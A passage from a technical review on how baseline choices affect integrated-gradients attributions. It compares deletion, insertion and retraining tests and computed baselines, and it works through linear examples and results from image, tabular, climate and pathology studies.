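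Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

The linear calculation predicts much of this. A blurred fill should favour a blurred baseline, and a mean fill should favour baselines whose average is close to the mean. Training samples and uniform noise both fit that description, since noise averages 0.5 and ImageNet photographs about 0.45. The calculation does not explain why training samples and uniform noise also did well with the blurred fill, so the match between baseline and fill is probably only part of the explanation.

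The article leaves to future work whether uniform baselines would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, and whether training-sample baselines would do better if it replaced pixels with those from another image. For a linear model, both would do better on average.

Another test in the article removed a whole box around each map's centre of mass, because removing a single pixel hides little when similar pixels around it still reveal its value. Every baseline did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. A random map's centre of mass is near the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the object, so this test barely separates good maps from bad ones.

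The comparison may have been unfair, according to the article, because every baseline got 500 samples, and baselines drawn from a distribution need more samples than constant ones. Different widths for the blur and the Gaussian noise might also have changed the baselines' ranking.

### Tests on tables

Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending. They used four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs. For each baseline, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

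Uniform noise and maximum distance often did no better here than a random baseline, although uniform noise was one of the strongest baselines for photographs. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines generally did well, though none was best everywhere. On the fraud data, all baselines performed about equally.

Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise imitates tabular data poorly because columns can have very different distributions. This could distort attributions even in a linear model. Suppose that incomes in a dataset run from 0 to 1,000,000 but average 40,000. Uniform noise over this range averages 500,000, so someone who earns 20,000 is 480,000 below the baseline and someone who earns 60,000 is 440,000 below it. Income gets a large attribution of the same sign for both, mainly because the column has a wide range. If the baseline is the average income instead, one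 person is 20,000 below it and the other is 20,000 above it, so their attributions have opposite signs. This problem doesn't arise with photographs because the middle of the brightness range is close to the average brightness.

The two experiments differ in other ways that could also matter, including the fills they used. The image test tracked the logit of a deep network, while Haug and colleagues tracked the classification performance of a network with only one hidden layer, which they chose because deeper networks tend to dampen noise in the input.

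Their explanation for the Gaussian baseline's success is less convincing. They suggest that the baseline resembles the data because many natural quantities follow a normal distribution. But this baseline is the row being explained plus noise, so it stays near that row however the data is distributed.

### Tests on digits and small photographs

Tan is a useful third case because it runs the same test on three networks. The test replaces pixels that have positive attributions with pixels from an input computed to make the model's prediction as uncertain as possible. Tan also proposes this input as the baseline for attribution. The score is the increase in the prediction's uncertainty, and higher scores are better.

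| Baseline | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Training-data average | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Tan's baseline | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
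| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

Uniform noise is among the weakest baselines on MNIST and among the strongest on CIFAR-10. This fits the explanation above. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which is far from the average MNIST pixel because most MNIST pixels are black, but much closer to the average of small colour photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average of the training data did no better than zero as a baseline on CIFAR-10.

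The test should favour Tan's baseline because it uses that baseline as its fill. On the fully connected network, Tan's baseline comes first by a clear margin. On the convolutional network, it ranks behind the zero baseline, and a single-colour version of it comes first with 0.542. On ResNet18, both kinds of noise score slightly higher than Tan's baseline. Matching the fill is therefore an advantage in these networks but does not guarantee first place. The results cannot show which baseline is best, since a different fill could have changed the order on every network.

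### What happens when only the fill changes

*Back to the Baseline* measured how much the fill matters. It ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one ResNet50, and then repeated the ranking with other fills. There were 11 in all:

- uniform noise and normally distributed noise
- zero, a random colour, and the mean and median colours of the dataset
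- the average colour of the photograph itself
- pixels shuffled across the whole photograph or within a small area
- two fills that scramble the photograph's spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it.

The deletion rankings changed so much between fills that a researcher could make a preferred method look good by choosing a fill that favored it. The rankings were just as unreliable on a vision transformer, tested with nine fills. These tests ranked attribution methods, but the same problem applies to ranking baselines, because integrated gradients with a black baseline and integrated gradients with a blurred one can be treated as two different methods.

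The paper also argues that the conflict between fills is already present in linear models, and supports this with two propositions. One holds that with a fill of zero, the best possible deletion score goes to gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion with a zero fill and RISE. All four rank the features by wᵢxᵢ. This is correct, and it is the calculation from the start of this section with r = 0. (The written proof loses a minus sign along the way, but arrives at the right order.)

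The other proposition concerns a test that adds noise to each removed feature instead of replacing it. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1. According to the paper, the best deletion score then goes to the plain gradient and to SmoothGrad, which in a linear model both rank features by their weights, largest first. The sign is wrong here. The noise averages 1/2, so after k features the average score is

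f(x) + ½ × (sum of the weights of the top k features)

Adding noise with a positive average to a feature raises the score, on average, if the feature's weight is positive. Starting with the largest weights raises the score fastest, which gives the worst deletion score. For example, suppose f = 2x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 3), and the noise averages 0.5. The gradient ranks x₁ first, and in that order the score rises from 5 to 6 and then to 6.5. The scores after the two steps average 6.25. Starting with x₂ gives 5.5 and then 6.5, which average 6, a lower and therefore better deletion score.

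The proposition becomes true if the noise has a negative average. With noise between −1 and 0, starting with x₁ gives scores of 4 and 3.5, and starting with x₂ gives 4.5 and 3.5, so the gradient's order is now better. If the noise averages zero, the average score stays at 5 and every order ties. The paper's wider claim still holds after this correction, because for the same model, a zero fill favours starting with x₂ and noise with a negative average favours starting with x₁.

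The propositions also describe a different kind of noise from the uniform noise that replaced pixels in the experiments. In a linear model, a test with uniform noise favours ranking pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), the order that integrated gradients gives with a mid-grey baseline.

### Why insertion rankings look more stable

On the ResNet50, the insertion rankings barely changed with the fill. *Back to the Baseline* offers a less favorable explanation for this than insertion being a more reliable measure of map quality.

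For each image in a test, it measured the distance to the nearest training image in the model's representation. A large distance means the image is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

The difference arises because the two curves are high at different stages. A deletion test starts with the intact photograph, and a good map makes the score fall quickly, so most of the area under the curve comes from nearly complete pictures. An insertion test starts with only fill, and a good map makes the score rise quickly, so the curve is already high while most of the picture is still missing.

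According to the paper, an insertion test therefore gives a high score to any map that makes the picture look familiar again in a few steps. The same maps do this well under almost any fill, so the rankings agree. The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it, because nobody varied only how unfamiliar the images were. The insertion rankings were less stable on the vision transformer.

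An insertion curve can also start from an image that the model already classifies confidently. When the researchers gave a ResNet50 images made entirely of fill, it confidently predicted a class for most of the fills.

In a deletion test, the score can also fall because the altered image is unfamiliar to the model, not only because the test removed evidence. To show this effect, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random removal order in its tests, with both zeros and noise as the fill. It concluded that both causes contribute to the fall. Random removal is therefore a useful control, since only the part of the fall beyond what it produces can count in a map's favour.

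Integrated gradients runs the model on blends it never saw in training, and deletion and insertion tests also use unfamiliar inputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether it is then odd to reject the tests for this, and leaves it open. Sharing the problem doesn't make the tests more reliable, though. If both the map and the test depend on how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, a good test score may only mean that the two kinds of input were unfamiliar in the same way.

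*Back to the Baseline* found a trade-off: the more information a standard fill removed, the further it pushed the image from the training data. Fills from an image generator are more realistic, but they can put back the removed evidence, as with the rose hips in the section on occlusion. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. With an accurate map, a deletion test removes the snow first, but the generator paints new snow. The classifier's score for "husky" stays high, so the map looks wrong. In another example from the paper, the test removed scattered random pixels for one map and a structured region for another. The generator rebuilt much the same picture from both, so the two maps got the same deletion score.

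### Subtracting deletion from insertion

A popular repair combines the two tests. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* introduced DiffID, which is based on the difference between them, to reduce the effect of unfamiliar images. As *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports it,

DiffID = Insertion − Deletion

and higher is better. On ImageNet with a ResNet18, for example, integrated gradients with a black baseline had an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097, so its DiffID was 0.159.

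To see why subtracting helps, suppose that covering half of a photograph lowers the score by 0.3, whichever half it is, because the picture looks odd. The run that removes the highest-ranked half and the run that removes the lowest-ranked half both include this loss, so subtracting cancels it and leaves the effect of *which* pixels the test removed.

*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) used a difference of this kind to compare its method with integrated gradients under several baselines. The spectral integrated gradients paper, whose scores for the standard method appeared in the previous section, varied the baseline for three methods. One of them, guided integrated gradients, changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. Spectral integrated gradients adds the picture's coarse structure before its detail.

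| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method has a different best baseline. Blur is best for the standard version, the average colour for the guided version, and zero for the spectral version. The ranking of the methods also changes with the baseline. The spectral version ranks first with zero and blur, while the guided version ranks first with the average colour and last with blur.

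The choice of baseline can also affect how much a new method appears to improve on an existing one. The spectral version beats standard integrated gradients by 0.189 with the usual baseline of zeros, but by only 0.010 with a blurred baseline.

The paper does not state which fill its insertion and deletion tests used for this comparison. If the fill was itself a blurred photograph, part of blur's advantage in the top row could come from the match between fill and baseline. The top row is therefore not enough reason for users of standard integrated gradients to switch to a blurred baseline.

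Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cannot remove the advantage a baseline has when it is also the fill. In the linear example, with the fill (0, 0), the difference is 3 for the baseline (0, 0) and 2 for the baseline (−1, 2). With the fill (−1, 2), the difference is 1 for the baseline (0, 0) and 4 for the baseline (−1, 2). Subtraction cancels the damage common to every feature order, but the fill also determines which order is best.

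Blücher and colleagues, whose comparison of fills for occlusion appeared earlier, proposed essentially the same measure under the name symmetric relevance gain. In their study, deletion tests with different fills ranked six attribution methods differently, and the combined measure made the rankings more consistent. *Back to the Baseline* then tried the measure on a ResNet50 with 12 methods and 10 fills, and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. It attributes the difference between the two results to the choice of fills, because the earlier study left out those that remove the most information. If so, the improvement is limited to fills that remove relatively little information.

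### Retraining the model after removal

Another repair is to train a new network on images that contain the fill. Hooker and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, ROAR (remove and retrain), in 2019. Researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the fill appears throughout the training images, the network can learn to ignore it. If accuracy still drops sharply, the removed pixels must have held information that the network could not get from the remaining ones.

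*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* ran this test on CIFAR-10, replacing removed pixels with the mean. Removing the half of the pixels that its own method ranked highest left a retrained network with about 30% accuracy, lower than for any of the other methods. Each method used its usual baseline, so the test doesn't show what changing the baseline would do.

As in the particle-physics experiment by Bardhan and colleagues, retraining measures whether features are useful for the task, not whether the original model used them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two features that carry nearly the same information. If a model uses only the first, an accurate map attributes the output entirely to that feature. When researchers remove it and retrain, the new model learns to use the second feature and performs just as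 well, so the accurate map does badly on the test.

The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map highlights the strokes of a handwritten 3 and the test replaces them all with grey, a grey 3 remains. A retrained network can learn to recognize such shapes and stay accurate even though every highlighted pixel is gone.

The amount of training required is another obstacle. Comparing ten baselines at five levels of removal means training 50 networks, and more if runs are repeated to check for random variation. This is manageable for a small network on CIFAR-10 but much harder for a large model.

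*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that retraining takes a lot of computation and that different tests rank attribution methods differently. It introduced ROAD, which skips the retraining and fills in the removed pixels in a way designed to hide the shape of the removed area. On ImageNet with a ResNet18, the spectral version of integrated gradients ranked first of ten methods under both DiffID and ROAD, but the two tests ranked some other methods differently. SAMP fell from third under DiffID to eighth under ROAD, while standard integrated gradients rose from eighth to fourth.

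### Choosing the test after seeing the results

With so many fills, scores and step sizes available, a researcher can find a test that supports almost any choice they favour. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this as a form of attack. It shows that innocent-looking changes to a test's settings can greatly alter the results across several datasets, models and attribution methods. It proposes ranking the methods under many settings and combining the rankings.

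Repeating the test with several fills would make it harder to favour a baseline by picking one convenient fill, but the result would still depend on which fills are used. If seven of ten fills are flat colours close to the average, a baseline of the average colour has an advantage in seven of the ten tests.

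## Can a good baseline be computed from the model?

Deletion and insertion tests can only compare baselines that someone has already proposed, and most of those are images that look empty to people. Some researchers instead compute a baseline from the network by searching for an input that is uninformative to the model.

### Images that look empty to people

A fill without information should give every class a nearly equal logit. Networks often respond strongly to images in which a person sees nothing, though, like the ResNet50 in *Back to the Baseline* that confidently classified images made entirely of fill. (That check covered eight fills and only one network. The main text says that the model was confident for "most" fills, but the appendix says "some".)

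Training also affects which images a model treats as empty. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) points out that a model trained on blurred or recoloured images can be as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original photograph. Tan gives the extreme case of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, for which a black baseline would be a perfect example of one class.

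### Baselines on the decision boundary

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) chooses a baseline according to how people use the model's prediction. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 0.5, the neutral value is 0.5, because the bank's decision changes there. The baseline is an input for which the model predicts exactly this value, so the attributions explain what pushed an applicant above or below the threshold.

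Many inputs have this score. Suppose the logit for default is 2 × debt − income, where debt and income both run from 0 to 1 and are spread evenly over the applicants. A logit of 0 means a risk of 0.5. An applicant with a debt of 0.9 and an income of 0.2 has a logit of 1.6, which three neutral baselines divide up very differently:

| Baseline (debt, income) | Logit at baseline | Attribution of debt | Attribution of income |
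|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| (1/2, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 0 | 1.13 | 0.47 |

With the first baseline, the applicant's income lowers the risk. With the other two, it raises it.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by treating features evenly. They set each feature that raises the score to quantile p of its distribution and each feature that lowers it to quantile 1 − p, using the same p for all of them. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from its lowest value to its highest, so it must cross the threshold at some p. In the example, debt is p and income is 1 − p. The logit is 3p − 1, which is 0 at p = 1/3, so the method picks the last row.

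This works for a single-layer model, where each feature either raises or lowers the score. In a deeper network, a feature can do both through different units. Izzo and colleagues therefore treat each unit as a small single-layer model and work backwards from the output to find the inputs that give each unit its neutral value. This requires copying units, and the number of baselines is the product of the layer widths. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units needs 100 baselines, while one with three such layers needs a million. Each copy also has its own baseline, so there is no single neutral applicant to inspect.

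The experiments used 100 synthetic datasets with five features each and a dataset of credit card clients. As the researchers removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the size of the logit steadily down to 0. If removed features take their baseline values, the logit must end at 0, because the method chooses a baseline whose logit is 0. In a retraining test, averaging over training samples did best on the synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. Haug and colleagues left the neutral baseline out of their comparison of baselines for tabular data because the method covered only certain architectures and they found no open-source code for it.

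The boundary search by Morasso and colleagues avoids copying units, but gives every input its own baseline.

### The input that leaves the model most undecided

A classifier with 1,000 classes has no single threshold. Tan's baseline is the input for which the model's predicted probabilities have the highest entropy:

x′ = argmax H(softmax(f(x))), where H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here f(x) is the list of logits and p_c is the probability of class c. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain and log 10, about 2.3, if all classes are equally likely. Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. The result does not depend on the photograph being explained, so one search per model is enough.

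Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables where the label depended on known features. Among baselines with the same value for every feature, those near the value with the highest entropy produced the maps closest to the known answer.

MNIST has no known correct attributions, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods as the reference. On two networks, the single-colour baseline that agreed best with the vote was close to the entropy peak. On two others, where the peak was far from zero, the best baselines shifted in the same direction as the peak but were more scattered. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the tables, because the vote included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and other methods that themselves use baselines. In Tan's removal test, the computed baseline scored best on only one of three networks, even though it was also used to fill in the removed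 inputs.

With two classes, entropy is highest when both have a probability of 0.5. All three baselines in the loan table therefore maximise it, so this objective can't be used to choose between them.

### An image that produces no activations

*Back to the Baseline* proposes a baseline image that produces all-zero activations in the layer before the network's output layer. The output layer then receives no signal from the image, so its logits equal its constant terms.

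The search takes place in the Fourier domain, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. The researchers fix the magnitudes r at the average for the dataset and search only over the phases φ:

φ* = argmin ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and f_ℓ gives the activations of the penultimate layer. Fixing the magnitudes gives the image the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph.

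The method is meant to improve on the trade-off between removing information (which the researchers measured by how much a fill lowered the logits) and staying close to the training data. An image with zero activations should do well on both. It passes no evidence to the last layer, and its distance to the nearest training image in the network's representation is at most the smallest activation norm of any training image. That bound could still be large if every training image activates the layer strongly.

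The computed image achieved a better trade-off than the standard fills. But both measures depend on activations that the search pushes towards zero, so some of the improvement is due to the choice of objective. The paper also notes that the search may miss the best solution because the problem is not convex.

Zero activations do not guarantee equal class probabilities either. If the last layer's constants for three classes are 0, 0 and 1, the third class has a probability of 58% even when all activations are zero. The researchers also designed the image as a fill for deletion and insertion tests, so their results do not show how it performs as a baseline for integrated gradients.

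### Unlearning the prediction

Choi and colleagues define absence as what remains after the model has partly forgotten the photograph. Their method has three steps:

1. Change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the photograph.
2. Keep the original network and search for a small change δ to the photograph, so that the original network's predictions on x + δ match the altered network's predictions on x.
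3. Use x + δ as the baseline and run ordinary integrated gradients on the original network.

They compared the method with standard integrated gradients and several other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. On a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position on the path and the model's confidence was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for standard integrated gradients. The new maps also changed less under an attack designed to alter the map without changing the predicted class. The 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 37%, compared with 20% for the standard method.

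The main weakness is how little the baseline differs from the photograph. The default settings fix the length of δ at 0.25. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a typical change of about 0.0006 per value. If values run from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A person would see the same goldfinch in both pictures. Choi and colleagues report that their baselines can erase important features, but a change this small can remove only the features' effect on the network.

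In a linear model with two classes, the attributions are proportional to the squared weights, as they are with the baseline of Morasso and colleagues, so every photograph gets the same map. A deep network's gradients vary between photographs, but the map still shows which tiny changes would reduce the model's confidence rather than which parts of the picture produced the prediction.

### Choosing an output instead of an image

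*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies the reference as a set of class probabilities. By default, every class has the same probability, as in Tan's ideal case. The method then chooses a path from the model's current prediction to this reference and looks for images whose predictions follow that path.

The path comes from Fisher–Rao geometry, a way of measuring distances between probability distributions. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. The shortest path between two distributions is then an arc on that sphere. If a two-class model starts out certain and ends at an even split, the halfway point on the arc is about 85% and 15%, compared with 75% and 25% on a straight line.

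Starting from the photograph, the algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels to bring the model's prediction closer to the next point on the arc. It limits how far each step can move the prediction and the pixels, and it penalises rough changes and rough images. For each pixel, it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's change at each step, then adds up the results over all steps. The attributions satisfy completeness relative to the last image reached, apart from numerical error.

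That last image is still a baseline in pixels, although nobody chose it directly, and it may not produce the intended prediction. On ResNet-50, without the limit on pixel movement, the average gap from equal probabilities was the same as for a prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes. Turning the limit on usually made the numerical integration more accurate but widened the gap.

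Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe had the best average score on five networks in an insertion test that also measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. Blur IG did better on ordinary insertion and deletion. The tests removed pixels by blurring them, and the researchers suggest this may have favoured Blur IG, whose path also uses blur.

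FRInGe is slow. It took 319 seconds to produce one map for ResNet-152, while integrated gradients with 300 steps took 15 seconds. A version that requires less computation treats all classes other than the explained one as a single class, and it scored better on ordinary insertion and deletion for five of the six networks.

### Changing the path instead

Another approach keeps an ordinary baseline and changes the path from it to the photograph. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* is based on the observation that a straight path introduces fine texture and noise at the same rate as large shapes. Networks can react erratically to fine detail, which adds speckle to the map.

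The method takes the difference between the photograph and the baseline, Δ = x − x′, separately for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns:

Δ = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each uᵢvᵢᵀ is a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal one, and σᵢ is its strength. In natural images, the strongest patterns usually describe the overall layout and the weakest describe texture and noise. The path introduces the strong patterns first:

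γ(α) = x′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(α)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The factor φᵢ rises from 0 to 1 as the method adds pattern i. With the paper's settings, the method adds the strongest pattern between α = 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between 0.6 and 1. It took only 16% longer than standard integrated gradients.

The baseline still determines Δ and therefore the patterns. It is also where the path starts, and its score determines what the attributions add up to. In a linear model, changing the path has no effect because the gradient is the same everywhere.

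In a nonlinear model, the new path can give a nonzero attribution to a pixel that matches the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black and the picture is two by two pixels, with the top left black and the other three white. The strongest pattern includes some brightness in the top left, so that pixel brightens to about 0.41, then returns to black as the second pattern cancels the first. The pixel gets a nonzero attribution if the gradient differs between the brightening and the darkening. This reduces the blind spot, but the attribution depends on shades that the pixel has in neither the baseline nor the picture.

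The spectral method's test scores varied less with the baseline than the standard method's, but the paper still lists the fixed baseline as a limitation. It also reports that ordering the patterns by strength is less useful for text.

### Removing evidence or cancelling it

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that an adversarial example can have a near-zero score while containing plenty of signal. A search guided only by the model's output can easily find such an input, because the score for a class falls whether the search removes evidence for that class or adds evidence against it.

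Suppose a model's "goldfinch" score is f = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the amount of yellow plumage and x₂ is the amount of a faint texture that lowers the score. The photograph is (1, 0), so its score is 1. The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a score of 0, but the first removes the plumage, while the second keeps it and adds the texture. The map therefore attributes the whole score to the plumage with the first baseline and to the absence of the texture with the second.

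Martino and Tschiatschek show that this is a practical concern. When they removed the smoothness penalties and the Fisher–Rao steps for one photograph, the model's uncertainty changed substantially, but the picture still looked much like the original and the attribution map was speckled. Across all six networks, the smoothness penalties improved most of the scores, but they add an assumption about what images should look like that does not come from the model.

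A computed baseline can look strange to people, but this is arguably not a problem, since the map explains the model and not human vision, so the baseline only has to be empty for the model. In the goldfinch example, (1, 1) isn't empty for the model, because the model responds to the plumage in it, though the neutral score doesn't show this.

### Several answers for one model, and different answers for two

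The solution an optimiser finds can depend on where it starts. In the loan example, gradient ascent on the entropy from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.6), while a search that starts at (0, 0) stays there. The applicant's income gets an attribution of 0.4 with the first end point as the baseline and −0.2 with the second.

This may be less of a problem for other objectives. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learned baseline values for Shapley attributions. Different starting points led to similar values, except for a few features with several local optima. The result doesn't show that searches for a neutral score or high entropy are equally stable.

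Baselines that depend on the model also make two models harder to compare. *Back to the Baseline* computed its zero-activation image for nine networks, and the images differed greatly with the architecture, the training data and the way the researchers had altered the training images. If two networks produce different maps of the same photograph, the difference could come from what the networks rely on, from their baselines, or from both.

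Two models that use the features identically can still get different maps. Suppose a second bank's model has the logit 2 × debt − income − 0.5. It gives debt and income the same weights as the first model, but the method of Izzo and colleagues selects the baseline (1/2, 1/2) for it. The same applicant's attributions are then 0.8 for debt and 0.3 for income, instead of 1.13 and 0.47. Each map is a correct account of how far the applicant is above that bank's threshold, but the difference could mislead a reader who wants to know whether the models treat debt differently. Any baseline shared by both models would give identical maps.

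### Testing a computed baseline

The evidence for these methods comes largely from tests that need a fill, so a method can again score well because it matches the fill. The insertion test by Choi and colleagues, for example, starts from an image they describe only as featureless.

The researchers also compared their methods with different sets of alternatives. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Martino and Tschiatschek included Tan's baseline or the neutral baseline in their main comparisons, and the ten methods compared with FRInGe did not include the unlearning method. The scores can't be combined into a ranking because the networks, fills and measures differ.

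## How should a baseline be chosen and reported?

None of the tests or searches so far has identified one best baseline, so the choice must depend on what the user wants the attribution map to explain. Researchers take two main positions. Some look for a neutral baseline, so that the map describes the input alone. Others treat the baseline as part of the question the map answers, and expect a different baseline to produce a different map.

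### Two meanings of neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that most networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, and they recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero. Morasso and colleagues also want a neutral baseline, but by neutral they mean an input on the decision boundary, where the model gives no class a higher score than the others.

With 1,000 classes, the two definitions of neutrality can agree, because equal probabilities give each class 0.001, which is close to zero. With two classes, they conflict. Suppose a model gives a skin photograph a 0.99 probability of melanoma and a 0.01 probability of a harmless mole. A baseline with a 0.01 probability of melanoma meets the near-zero definition, but the model classifies it as a harmless mole with a probability of 0.99. A baseline on the decision boundary has a 0.5 probability of melanoma. The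 attributions add up to 0.98 with the near-zero baseline and 0.49 with the boundary baseline. The definition also determines what the map explains, which is why the model predicted melanoma rather than a harmless mole in the first case, and why it didn't give them equal probabilities in the second.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a DeepLIFT reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They expect the answer to require knowledge of the field, and sometimes more than one reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise describes having to name a baseline as an advantage of integrated gradients, because it makes the question explicit.

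### Four questions about one temperature map

A climate study by Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), *Carefully choose the baseline*, develops the second position. The researchers used 80 climate model runs covering 1850 to 2100, all with the same greenhouse gas scenario. Each run has its own random weather, so averaging over the runs leaves mainly the warming caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases. They trained a small network to predict each year's global average temperature over all runs from a single run's temperature map for that year, which has 10,512 grid cells. To do this well, the network must ignore temporary patterns such as El Niño. Its average error on runs not used in training was about 0.07 °C.

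They then explained a single prediction, 15.4 °C for one run's map of 2022, with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attributions add up to | Question | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why isn't the prediction 0 °C? | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
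| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions for two of the questions but not for the first, while many tropical regions matter only for the first. DeepSHAP gave almost the same four maps as integrated gradients, so the differences between the maps come from the baselines rather than the attribution method.

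Mamalakis and colleagues read the first map as a sign that the network has learned how heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0 °C. The difference factor is a simpler explanation. In a nearly linear network, each cell's credit is roughly a weight times its temperature in °C. The tropics and inland Antarctica can both get a lot of credit because their temperatures are far from zero. Much of the high ground around the Himalayas averages close to 0 °C over the year and would get little credit even with a large weight. A baseline of zeros represents the freezing point of water only because the data are in Celsius. In kelvin, it would represent absolute zero and give yet another map.

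The comparison with 2025 supports a firmer conclusion. The 2025 map has a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific that the 2022 map lacks, yet the region received little attribution. Because the input and baseline differed greatly there, the average gradient must have been small. This is good evidence that the network ignores the pattern, as it should. Low attribution would not have shown this if the input and baseline had matched in that region.

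The study covers one prediction from one small network and compares the maps by eye. It still shows that choosing a baseline can be a scientific decision as well as a technical one.

Mamalakis and colleagues consider the choice of baseline important in classification too, but they argue that the classes already supply a contrast, so a single uninformative baseline should be enough. But a class only determines which output to explain. A doctor could compare a suspicious mole with healthy skin or with a photograph of the same mole a year earlier, and the output to explain would be the melanoma score either way. More than one input can also be uninformative. In the earlier linear example, two baselines with a score of 0 put the features in opposite orders.

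### Explaining tumour slides against normal ones

Researchers in pathology have chosen baselines that contrast with the class of the input. A scan of a tissue slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into patches, and a separate network turns each patch into a list of numbers for the classifier. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) found the usual baselines unsuitable for these lists. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, the average patch leans towards the most common class, and a random patch may come from the same class as the slide. The researchers instead drew baseline patches from 30 slides of the opposite class, such as slides without a tumour when the input slide had one.

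Their method also changes the quantity that the map explains. Write f(z) for the classifier's list of logits on an input z. Contrastive integrated gradients explains the squared distance between these logits and the logits at the baseline:

D(z) = ‖f(z) − f(x′)‖²

D is 0 at the baseline, so the attributions add up to D(x). For a linear model with a single logit, the new attributions are the old ones multiplied by a constant:

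CIGᵢ(x) = (f(x) − f(x′)) × IGᵢ(x)

The order of features by absolute attribution therefore stays the same. The method can change it only in models that are nonlinear or have several logits.

To test the maps, Vu and colleagues started with patches from the opposite class and replaced them with the slide's own patches, highest-ranked first. A higher score is better and means that the classifier predicted the correct class sooner. The table shows some of their results for CLAM, a widely used slide classifier.

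| Tissue | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.603 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.312 |
| Clear cell kidney cancer | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.776 |

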